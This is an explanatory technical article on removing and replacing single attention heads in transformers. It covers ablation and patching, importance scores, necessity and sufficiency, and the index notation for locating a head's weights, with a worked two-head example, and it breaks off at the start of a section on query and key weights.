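# Removing and replacing the weights of single attention heads in transformers

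## What an attention head is and why researchers remove one

A transformer is a type of neural network, introduced in 2017 for machine translation, that now underlies nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Transformers that generate text output a probability for every token that might come next. A transformer has a stack of layers, each of which usually contains an attention layer, which lets one position in the text use information from another, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. An attention layer consists of several smaller units, called attention heads, that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that researchers have used for much of this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all.

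Each attention head has its own slices of the layer's weight matrices, so a researcher can delete one head, or swap it for another, without changing any other parameter. Researchers do this to find out how much a single head matters to a given behaviour of the model. This is hard to establish, and much of the literature is about how to do it.

### How an attention layer moves information

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every later component reads the vector at a position and adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it. The model converts the final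 vector into probabilities for the next token.

GPT-2 small tends to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model makes that prediction at the last token, "to". That word doesn't identify Mary, so some head has to move the name there from earlier in the sentence.

The head does this with four sets of weights. At the position that needs information, it computes a query, which is roughly a description of that information. At every position it could read from, it computes a key, which describes the information available there, and a value, which is the content to copy. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets. The shares add up to 1, and the full table of them for a text is the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values according to the shares, and its output projection converts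 the result into a vector that it adds to the residual stream at the reading position.

Queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, while values and the output projection determine what it copies from them and how it writes that information. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two functions are separable and that each reduces to one matrix per head.

Layers have many heads because a single head can take only one weighted average per position. Completing the sentence about Mary calls for several lookups (which names have appeared, which of them has appeared twice), and 12 heads can make 12 lookups at once. Elhage and colleagues show that giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results is the same calculation as the usual textbook one, which stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Removing a head therefore means taking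 one term out of a sum. The layers that follow then receive a different residual stream and may behave differently themselves, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the result.

### What attention patterns leave open

The easiest way to judge a head is to plot its attention pattern. The pattern alone doesn't establish that the head produces the answer, even if the head puts most of its attention on "Mary" at the final "to".

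GPT-2 small contains a counterexample. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes sentences of this kind and identified 26 heads that are mainly responsible. Three late heads, called "name movers", attend to the correct name and copy it towards the output. Two other heads also attend to names and share the name movers' other properties, but they write in the opposite direction, which makes the correct name less likely. An attention plot would not show this difference, because it shows only where a head attends, and the two groups differ only in what they write.

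A separate worry is that heavy attention to a word may have little influence on the output. Researchers disputed this in 2019. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied text classifiers with an attention mechanism on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in order. One classifier gave a film review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative, with its attention concentrated on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed a different attention pattern that favoured the word "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) ran related tests and came to a milder conclusion, that attention "noisily predicts" how important an input is.

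Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), questioned whether such alternative patterns prove anything. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the reply found that the artificial patterns performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the learned ones may still carry information. Jain and Wallace's own results are consistent with this. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37 in the recurrent classifiers and about 0.65 in simpler ones that processed each word separately. Attention maps are therefore more trustworthy when each position still holds only its own word, which is no longer true in a transformer after the first layer.

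In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to sort elliptic curves, a kind of mathematical object, into two classes from a list of 128 numbers. In one head of a representative model, position 11 received about 10% of the attention and position 31 less than 1%. But when Konda overwrote the positions one at a time, position 31 had the largest effect on the answer and position 11 was not among the top ten. The individual effects were small. The attention pattern matched the general importance of prime-numbered positions, but it did not show which of them mattered most.

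The same thing happens when researchers use patterns to choose heads. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ranked the 324 heads of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes. Deleting the top 50 heads lowered the score for predicting the effects of switching genes off from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not a statistically significant change. Deleting 20 heads at random lowered it to 0.697. Both drops are tiny, so I would not read much into the random result, but the top-ranked heads were clearly not the ones this task depended on.

 

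Heads that look idle can also affect a model's predictions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the results of ablating heads one at a time in the Pythia language models. Many of the heads with the largest effect on the correct token's probability were attention sinks, in which every position attends to the first token regardless of the text. This was most common in early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

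*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes grades of causal evidence. Observing a model supports claims about correlations. To claim that a component affects the output, a researcher has to change the component and measure the effect, and the claim then covers only the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had shown. Attention plots are still useful as a source of hypotheses, which is how Kadem and Zheng (2026) treat them in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of the field's move towards intervention.

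### Weights or activations, removal or replacement

A researcher can intervene on a head by editing its weights, the numbers set during training, or its activations, the numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular text. Either kind of edit can remove the head (ablation) or put something else in its place (replacement).

| | Edit the weights | Edit the activations |
|---|---|---|
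| Remove the head | Weight ablation: set the head's slice of a weight matrix to zero | Activation ablation: overwrite the head's output with zeros or an average while the model runs |
| Replace the head | Weight replacement, or weight patching: insert another model's slice for that head | Activation patching: insert the head's output from another run or another model |

Removing a head by editing its weights can have the same effect as removing it by editing its activations. Zeroing the head's output weights and overwriting its output with zeros at every position both remove the same term from the sum.

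When researchers replace a head, it matters a great deal whether they copy its output or its weights. Suppose a base model ignores instructions and a further-trained version follows them. If a researcher copies one head's output from the trained model into the base model, and the base model then follows instructions, the cause may be earlier layers of the trained model, whose results the head only passed on. If the researcher copies the head's weights instead, the head uses the base model's own residual stream, so a success points to something in the head's own parameters. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *Weight Patching* for this reason. A failure is harder to interpret, because the head may need inputs that the base model does not produce.

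Removal and replacement also measure different things. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component disturbs the answer if the component handles any of these. Replacing its activation with the one from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching (replacement) over ablation (removal) in most situations, though the result then applies only to what differs between the two prompts.

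Zero is also an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's usual output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and switched to the head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place but discards which name it is.

### Scoring the effect of an edit

Researchers usually summarise such an experiment in one number per head, the importance score:

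$$\text{importance of head } h = \text{baseline performance} - \text{performance after editing } h$$

A positive score means that the model got worse, and a negative score means that it did better without the head. The score depends on the task, the texts and the type of edit as well as on the head. It also depends on how the researcher measures performance, for which there are three common choices:

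- Accuracy is the share of test items the model gets right. If it answers 95 of 100 correctly before the edit and 80 after, the score is 15 percentage points.
- The log-probability of the right answer is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. If the probability of "Mary" falls from 50% to 25%, the score is about 0.7.
- Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts running text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between. If it rises from 20 to 25, the score is 5, with the subtraction reversed because lower perplexity is better.

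Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token, and many studies report the loss itself. For instance, *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a head's score as the expected rise in cross-entropy when the head is masked. It uses the median of the masked results because removing a head occasionally makes the loss rise sharply on a few examples, which would dominate a mean.

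The measures can give different impressions of the same model. Across 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. An edit could lower that probability considerably without changing which name the model prefers, and accuracy would stay the same. Heimersheim and Nanda add that accuracy can also exaggerate a component's importance, by giving all the credit to whichever one tips the answer over the threshold. They put most trust in the logit difference, a measure closely related to log-probability that compares the model's raw scores for the right answer and a chosen wrong one. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the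 wrong one.

Even a well-measured drop is weak evidence of what the head computes. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, calculates the score from log-probabilities in this way and ranks the claims that researchers can make. An intervention effect ranks above correlation and decodability (whether the information can be read out of the activations), but below a contribution specific to one task. The highest claim is an account of the head's mechanism.

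### Necessity and sufficiency

A head is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if inserting it alone restores the behaviour. Testing sufficiency requires a setting where the behaviour is missing, such as a base model before further training or a prompt with the crucial words changed.

A head can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, and vice versa. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, two heads feed a third component. If that component needs both, removing either head breaks the behaviour and inserting only one doesn't restore it, so each head is necessary but not sufficient. If one head is enough, inserting either restores the behaviour and removing either changes nothing. A researcher who only ran removals would then give both heads a score of zero. Something close to this occurs in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues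 found backup heads that start copying the name when the usual name movers are removed.

The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, describes inserting activations from a bad example into a good one as a test of necessity, and the reverse as a test of sufficiency. It lists zeroing separately, as a measure of what removal does, because zeroing can push a model into states it never reaches in normal use.

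Joshi and colleagues define "necessary" more strictly. To them, a component is necessary for a particular input if the output would have been different without it, and an average drop over many prompts does not establish this. They still regard running both tests as a practical step in the right direction. Most head experiments report averages, so researchers who call a head necessary usually mean that it is necessary on average for the prompts they tried.

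## How index and matrix notation separates one head from the rest

To edit the weights of one head, a researcher must know which numbers in the layer's matrices belong to it. An attention layer stores the weights of all its heads together in four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and nothing in a saved model marks where one head ends and the next begins. The order in which the model's code divides its vectors among the heads determines these boundaries.

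### The slices that belong to one head

Let $X$ be the input to an attention layer, with one row per token and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the length of a residual stream vector. Most models normalise the residual stream before the attention layer, and in those models $X$ is the normalised version. The layer has $H$ heads, whose queries, keys and values are vectors of length $d_h$, the width of a head. Usually $d_h = d/H$. In GPT-2 small, $d = 768$ and $H = 12$, so $d_h = 64$.

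W_Q, W_K and W_V each have $d$ rows and $Hd_h$ columns, while W_O has $Hd_h$ rows and $d$ columns. Head $h$ owns the positions in the index set

$$I_h = \{(h-1)d_h + 1, \ldots, h d_h\}$$

In GPT-2 small, $I_1$ runs from 1 to 64, $I_2$ from 65 to 128, and $I_{12}$ from 705 to 768. Every position from 1 to 768 falls in exactly one of the twelve sets.

Write $W[:,I]$ for the columns of $W$ listed in $I$, and $W[I,:]$ for the rows. The four slices of head $h$ are then

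$$W_Q^h = W_Q[:,I_h], \quad W_K^h = W_K[:,I_h], \quad W_V^h = W_V[:,I_h], \quad W_O^h = W_O[I_h,:]$$

W_Q, W_K and W_V turn a long residual stream vector into the head's short query, key and value vectors, so the head's coordinates correspond to columns of these matrices. W_O takes a short vector from the head as input, so the head's coordinates correspond to rows of W_O. In GPT-2 small, one head's slices of the four matrices contain 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, about 0.16% of the model.

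### Why concatenating the heads equals adding them

The layer first computes $XW_Q$, $XW_K$ and $XW_V$ for all heads at once. Each column of a matrix product depends on only one column of the right-hand matrix. The columns of $XW_Q$ listed in $I_h$ therefore equal $XW_Q^h$ and do not depend on the weights of other heads. The same holds for keys and values.

Head $h$ uses its queries and keys to compute its attention pattern,

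$$A^h = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_Q^h)(XW_K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + C\right)$$

Here softmax turns each row of scores into attention shares, and the causal mask $C$ stops a token from attending to later ones. The head's weighted average of its values is $Z^h = A^h X W_V^h$, a matrix with one row of length $d_h$ per token.

The textbook version puts $Z^1, \ldots, Z^H$ side by side in one wide matrix $Z$ and multiplies it by W_O. For token $t$ and coordinate $j$ of the residual stream, the result is

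$$(ZW_O)_{tj} = \sum_{k=1}^{Hd_h} Z_{tk}(W_O)_{kj} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\,\sum_{k \in I_h} Z_{tk}(W_O)_{kj} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} (Z^h W_O^h)_{tj}$$

The first step is the definition of matrix multiplication. The second sorts the terms by head, which is allowed because every $k$ lies in exactly one index set. The third holds because the columns of $Z$ listed in $I_h$ are $Z^h$ and the matching rows of W_O are $W_O^h$. Since this is true for every $t$ and $j$,

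$$ZW_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} Z^h W_O^h$$

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) writes attention as this sum from the start and multiplies each head's term by a gate $\xi_h$, which is 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it. This has the same effect as multiplying $W_O^h$ by $\xi_h$.

The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so swapping all four slices of head 3 with those of head 7 leaves the layer's output unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general rule that any reordering of the heads preserves the output if it is applied to all four matrices. A head's number therefore identifies it only within one model and the copies trained from that model. Head 3 in one model has no special relation to head 3 in a separately trained model.

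### A worked example with two heads

Take a layer with two tokens, two heads, $d = 2$ and $d_h = 1$. Let $X$ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so token 1 has the vector (1, 0) and token 2 has (0, 1). The weights are

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} \ln 3 & 0 \\ 0 & \ln 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

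With heads of width 1, $I_1 = \{1\}$ and $I_2 = \{2\}$. Head 1's weights are the first column of W_Q, W_K and W_V and the first row of W_O, and head 2's weights are the second column and second row of the same matrices.

At token 2, both heads have the query 1. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, so scores of ln 3 and 0 become 3 and 1, and the attention splits three to one.

| At token 2 | Head 1 | Head 2 |
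|---|---|---|
| Scores for tokens 1 and 2 | ln 3 and 0 | 0 and ln 3 |
| Attention shares | 3/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 3/4 |
| Values at tokens 1 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 4 |
| Weighted average $Z^h$ | 1.5 | 3 |
| Output weights $W_O^h$ | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Vector written to the residual stream | (1.5, 1.5) | (3, −3) |

The two written vectors add up to (4.5, −1.5). The concatenated form gives the same answer:

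$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 + 3 & 1.5 - 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A causal mask would change nothing here, because token 2 comes last and can attend to both tokens anyway.

### The QK and OV matrices

The slices of a head never act alone. If $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the input rows for two tokens, the score for attending from $t$ to $s$ is, before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$,

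$$(x_t W_Q^h)(x_s W_K^h)^\top = x_t \, W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top x_s^\top$$

The query and key slices enter only through the product $W_{QK}^h = W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top$, the head's QK matrix. The other two slices appear next to each other in the head's term of the sum, $A^h X W_V^h W_O^h$, and their product $W_{OV}^h = W_V^h W_O^h$ is the OV matrix. The whole head is then

$$\operatorname{head}_h(X) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{X W_{QK}^h X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + C\right) X W_{OV}^h$$

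For the two heads of the example,

$$W_{QK}^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ \ln 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{QK}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \ln 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{OV}^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{OV}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 4 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

These matrices are easier to read than the slices. The only nonzero entry of $W_{QK}^1$ is in row 2 and column 1, so head 1 directs attention from token 2 to token 1. The first row of $W_{OV}^1$, (2, 2), is what the head writes when it attends fully to token 1. When 3/4 of its attention is on token 1, it writes (1.5, 1.5), as in the table.

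Both matrices are $d$ by $d$, but their rank is at most $d_h$. In GPT-2 small they are 768 × 768, yet an OV matrix can respond to at most 64 independent directions in the residual stream and write to at most 64. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying these products out while running the model would be very inefficient, and they advise keeping the two factors separate even for analysis. For example, the nonzero eigenvalues of the 768 × 768 product $W_V^h W_O^h$ equal those of the 64 × 64 product $W_O^h W_V^h$, which can be computed much faster.

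GPT-2 also adds constant vectors, called biases, to its queries, keys, values and layer output. The output bias comes after the sum and belongs to no head. With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$, the score becomes

$$(x_t W_Q^h + b_Q)(x_s W_K^h + b_K)^\top = x_t W_{QK}^h x_s^\top + b_Q (W_K^h)^\top x_s^\top + (\text{terms without } s)$$

The softmax normalizes over tokens $s$ for a fixed $t$, so terms that don't depend on $s$ cancel. The key bias therefore has no effect in GPT-2, while the query bias raises the attention scores of some tokens regardless of $t$.

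Value biases make it less clear what belongs to a head. A head's attention shares add up to 1, so its value bias $b_V^h$ contributes the same vector, $b_V^h W_O^h$, at every position. TransformerLens, a widely used software library, moves these constants into the layer's output bias by default. Its documentation, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, justifies this on the grounds that such a constant has nothing to do with the particular head. The move doesn't change the intact model's output, but it changes what ablation removes. Zeroing $Z^h$ removes the constant in the original GPT-2 code but leaves it in place in TransformerLens.

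### Different weights, same head

The head depends on its slices only through two products, so many different sets of weights give the same head. Let $M$ and $N$ be any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrices, and replace the slices by

$$W_Q^h M, \quad W_K^h (M^{-1})^\top, \quad W_V^h N, \quad N^{-1} W_O^h$$

The new QK matrix is $W_Q^h M M^{-1} (W_K^h)^\top$, and the new OV matrix is $W_V^h N N^{-1} W_O^h$. $M$ and $N$ cancel with their inverses, so the head attends to the same tokens and writes the same vectors, even though every entry of all four slices may have changed.

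In the example, $N$ is a single number. With $N = 2$, head 1's value column becomes (4, 0) and its output row becomes (0.5, 0.5). Its weighted average at token 2 doubles from 1.5 to 3, but it still writes 3 × (0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 1.5), so the layer's output is unchanged. In the table, head 2's weighted average was twice head 1's, and now both are 3. Since rescaling can change the weighted averages without affecting what the layer computes, only the written vectors are safe to compare between heads.

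For a 64-wide head, $M$ and $N$ contain 4,096 free numbers each. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) cites an earlier theorem showing that there is normally no further freedom. Suppose two attention layers compute the same function for every input, all their slices have full rank, and no two heads within a layer share a QK matrix. Then the layers have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and inserting matrices like $M$ and $N$ can turn one layer into the other. The rank and QK conditions hold for almost all possible weights. The theorem covers attention without rotary position encoding.

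This is a good argument for treating heads as units. The layer's function determines which QK and OV matrices occur in it, so the code's division of the columns into blocks of 64 is more than a programmer's convenience. The exception is heads that share a QK matrix. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that one head can be split into two such heads, one with a fraction $\alpha$ of the OV matrix and the other with the rest. The layer's output does not depend on $\alpha$, so there is no fact about how much each of the two contributes. Real heads rarely have exactly the same QK matrix, but heads with very similar attention patterns come close to this case.

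The individual columns within a slice have no similar protection. Elhage and colleagues point out that queries, keys and values have no privileged basis, so their separate coordinates have no special status. Deleting one column of $W_V^h$ and the matching row of $W_O^h$ therefore removes a piece of the head that depends on an arbitrary choice of $N$. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that, for a product of two full-rank matrices, this piece can have any size at or above the product's smallest nonzero singular value, depending on the choice of $N$.

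The freedom also undermines some shortcuts for ranking heads, such as scoring a head by the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights. If $W_Q^h$ becomes $c$ times larger and $W_K^h$ becomes $c$ times smaller, the model's predictions stay the same, but the query gradient shrinks by a factor of $c$ and the key gradient grows by $c$. Kim proves that suitable factors can produce any ranking of the heads. In one layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, Kim reversed the order of all 12 heads without changing any predictions. Kim also used such a ranking to prune 22 heads from an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, once before rescaling and once after. The two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is about chance.

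Kim chose the rescalings in these tests, so the problem may be smaller in ordinary models. Reversing the DistilBERT ranking took factors between 0.159 and 4.53, whereas in eight public models factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to give paired matrices equal size. But some compression methods routinely rescale weights, and a later pruning step would then use an arbitrary ranking. Scores based on removing a head's whole term, or on the gradient with respect to a gate, avoid this problem because $Z^h W_O^h$ is the same in all coordinates.

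### How rotary position encoding restricts the freedom

The argument so far assumes that information about word order is already in $X$. This holds for GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each token at the start. Most recent language models use rotary position encoding instead, which rotates every query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. It treats the $d_h$ coordinates as $d_h/2$ pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. For tokens at positions $m$ and $n$, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between them, and the score becomes

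$$x_m W_Q^h \, R_{m-n} \, (W_K^h)^\top x_n^\top$$

A head therefore has a separate QK matrix for each distance. The rotation $R_{m-n}$ also stands between $M$ and its inverse, so they cancel only if $M$ commutes with the rotations ($M R_{m-n} = R_{m-n} M$).

Few matrices do. For a single pair of coordinates, commuting with a rotation means commuting with a quarter turn (unless the rotation is by a multiple of 180 degrees), and multiplying out

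$$\begin{pmatrix} p & q \\ r & s \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} p & q \\ r & s \end{pmatrix}$$

gives $p = s$ and $q = -r$. Such a matrix rotates the pair and rescales it, and can do nothing else. $M$ cannot mix different pairs either, because they rotate at different speeds. Tran and colleagues prove that, apart from reordering heads and the unrestricted $N$, these are normally the only changes that preserve a layer with rotary encoding.

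For a head 128 wide, the free numbers in $M$ drop from 16,384 to 128, two for each of the 64 pairs. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to make models easier to compress, but it considers only rotations, which leaves 64 angles, too few for its purpose. The value and output slices keep their full freedom because the positional rotation affects only queries and keys. One can still multiply a whole query slice by $c$ and divide the key slice by $c$, so Kim's objection to gradient rankings applies to these models too.

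### Rows and columns in papers and code

Some papers write a token's vector as a row and others as a column, and this choice determines whether a head's slice consists of rows or columns.

| | Token vectors | Head's share of W_Q, W_K and W_V | Head's share of W_O | Order of the OV product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | Columns | Rows ($d_h \times d$) | Columns ($d \times d_h$) | Output × value |
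| Elhage and colleagues | Columns | Rows ($d_h \times d$) | Columns ($d \times d_h$) | Output × value |
| Sun and colleagues | Rows | Columns ($d \times d_h$) | Rows ($d_h \times d$) | Value × output |

The notation above follows the row convention of Sun and colleagues, who also use an index set for each head. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, and converting between the two conventions requires transposing every slice. This also transposes the OV matrix, so head 1's OV matrix in the example would have (2, 2) as its first column instead of its first row. The QK matrix doesn't change, because Elhage and colleagues define it as $W_Q^\top W_K$ and the transposes cancel. They also leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, which only rescales the scores. The TransformerLens library uses row vectors, and according to its documentation of *transformer_lens.components*, its OV product is in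 the opposite order from that of Elhage and colleagues.

The rows and columns of W_O are easy to confuse, because W_O is usually square and the program runs without an error either way. In the row convention, the columns of W_O listed in $I_h$ contain weights from every head. Huang found a closely related mistake in existing code, which zeroed a head-sized piece of the layer's output after W_O had mixed the heads.

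The standard linear layer in PyTorch, the most common neural network library, stores each matrix transposed. In a model built from these layers, the rows of the stored query matrix and the columns of the stored output matrix listed in $I_h$ belong to head $h$, even if the accompanying paper uses row vectors.

GPT-2's code differs in two ways. Its matrices are not transposed, and it fuses W_Q, W_K and W_V into one matrix with 768 rows and 2,304 columns. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* includes a function for pruning heads, which takes a set of column numbers and repeats it with offsets of one and two times 768 to reach the keys and values. For the third head of GPT-2 small, the columns are

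- 129 to 192 for the query slice,
- 897 to 960 for the key slice,
- 1,665 to 1,728 for the value slice.

The output slice is rows 129 to 192 of a separate matrix. The Pythia models also fuse the three matrices, but they keep each head's query, key and value weights together and store the result transposed. In a Pythia model with heads 64 wide, the third head's query, key and value weights are in rows 385 to 576.

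Counting from zero also causes indexing errors. Huang calls the first head "Layer 0 Head 0", as is usual in code, while Michel and colleagues number heads from 1. With zero-based numbers, head $i$ occupies positions $i d_h$ to $(i+1)d_h - 1$. TransformerLens avoids most of these errors by storing each head's slices separately, so a researcher can find them by layer and head number alone. In other software, a researcher can check the indices by computing all $H$ terms from the extracted slices, adding them and the output bias together, and comparing the sum with the layer's actual output.

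### Grouped-query attention

In many current models, heads share some of their weights. According to *PeekKV* (2026), most open-weight models now use grouped-query attention. In this design, a layer has $H$ query heads but only $G$ sets of key and value weights, and each set serves a group of $r = H/G$ query heads. This saves memory when the model generates text, because it stores fewer keys and values for earlier tokens.

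W_Q and W_O keep their size, and head $h$ still owns the columns and rows listed in $I_h$. W_K and W_V shrink to $Gd_h$ columns, as *HydraHead* (2026) sets out, and a second index is necessary to find the right ones. Query head $h$ uses the key and value set

$$g(h) = \left\lceil \frac{h}{r} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Its key and value weights are the columns in

$$J_{g(h)} = \{(g(h)-1)d_h + 1, \ldots, g(h)\, d_h\}$$

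Code that counts from zero rounds down instead, so that query head $i$ uses set $\lfloor i/r \rfloor$, as in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026).

Llama 3 8B, for instance, has 32 query heads of width 128 and 8 key and value sets, so $r = 4$. Query head 6 uses columns 641 to 768 of W_Q. It shares key set 2, in columns 129 to 256 of W_K, with query heads 5, 7 and 8. A researcher who ignored the grouping and took columns 641 to 768 of W_K would get key set 6, which serves query heads 21 to 24. The program would report no error, because W_K has 1,024 columns.

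Each query head still has its own QK and OV matrices,

$$W_{QK}^h = W_Q[:,I_h]\,(W_K[:,J_{g(h)}])^\top, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_V[:,J_{g(h)}]\,W_O[I_h,:]$$

and the layer's output is still an exact sum of one term per query head. But the key and value factors are the same for every head in the group. If a researcher adds a matrix $\Delta$ to the key slice, the QK matrix of each head in the group changes by $W_Q[:,I_h]\,\Delta^\top$, which is different for each head and generally zero for none of them. No edit to those columns can affect query head 6 alone. Sun and colleagues therefore restrict a head's slice to its query and output weights when they copy heads between models.

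This leaves less freedom to change weights without changing what the head computes. Once $M$ has altered the shared key slice, all $r$ query slices in the group need the same $M$ to compensate. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) applies this rule when aligning two models and fits a single rotation to the shared key head and all its query heads. Reordering is also more limited. When *More Value per Key* (2026) moves key and value heads to new positions, each one's whole block of query heads must move with it, along with their rows of $W_O$. Query heads can swap positions freely only within their own group.

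## What each edit to a head's weights removes

Head $h$ adds the term $A^h X W_V^h W_O^h$ to the layer's output, and its query and key slices affect this term only through the attention pattern $A^h$. Zeroing the value or output slice therefore makes the term zero, at least in a layer without biases. Zeroing the query or key slice changes the pattern, but the head still adds a term to the output.

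In the two-head example, head 1 writes (1.5, 1.5) at token 2 and head 2 writes (3, −3), so the layer's output is (4.5, −1.5). An edit that removes only head 1 should leave (3, −3).

### Output and value weights

Head 1's output slice is the first row of W_O, which is (1, 1). Setting this row to zero leaves head 1's attention shares and its weighted average of 1.5 unchanged, but the head writes 1.5 × (0, 0) = (0, 0). The layer's output is then (3, −3).

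Zeroing head 1's value column gives the same result. The head's values at both tokens become 0, so their weighted average is 0 and the head writes nothing.

The two edits have different effects when the head has a value bias, as every head in GPT-2 does (*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, 2026). Suppose head 1's value bias is 0.5. Its values are then 2.5 and 0.5, their weighted average is 3/4 × 2.5 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 2, and the intact head writes (2, 2). Zeroing the value column leaves the bias in place, so both values become 0.5. Their weighted average is then 0.5 for any attention shares, and the head still writes (0.5, 0.5).

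In general, zeroing $W_V^h$ leaves the constant $b_V^h W_O^h$ in place, while zeroing $W_O^h$ removes it too. In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) set every value bias in the language model RoBERTa-base to zero, and the largest change in the final layer's activations was between 1 and 10. Doing the same to the key biases, which cancel in the softmax, changed none of those activations by more than 0.0001. The test altered all heads at once, so it doesn't give the size of one head's constant, but it shows that researchers can't assume value biases are negligible.

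To remove the head completely through its value weights, a researcher also has to zero its value bias, $b_V^h$. One way to avoid forgetting the bias is to treat it as a weight. Elhage and colleagues point out in their Transformer Circuits framework that a model with biases can be rewritten as an equivalent model without them by folding the biases into the weights. If every row of $X$ has an extra coordinate that is always 1, the value bias becomes an extra row of $W_V$, and zeroing the head's columns, including their entries in that row, removes the bias too.

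TransformerLens moves these constants into the layer's output bias, so the (0.5, 0.5) in the example is no longer part of head 1's output. Zeroing either slice of head 1 then removes (1.5, 1.5), whereas zeroing the output slice in the original model removes (2, 2). The output bias does not change when a head's slices are edited, or even when all of W_O is zeroed.

According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the library applies a similar conversion to the normalisation step before the attention layer, which in many models also adds a constant vector. It folds this vector into the query, key and value biases, and creates those biases in models such as GPT-Neo that had none. Zeroing a value slice in the original GPT-Neo removes the head entirely, including the part that comes from the normalisation constant. After the conversion, that part is in the output bias,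 so zeroing the slice doesn't remove it. I don't think either version is wrong, because the constant is the same for every text and so carries no information about the text. But two researchers who zero the same slice can get different scores if only one of them has converted the weights.

### Query and key weights

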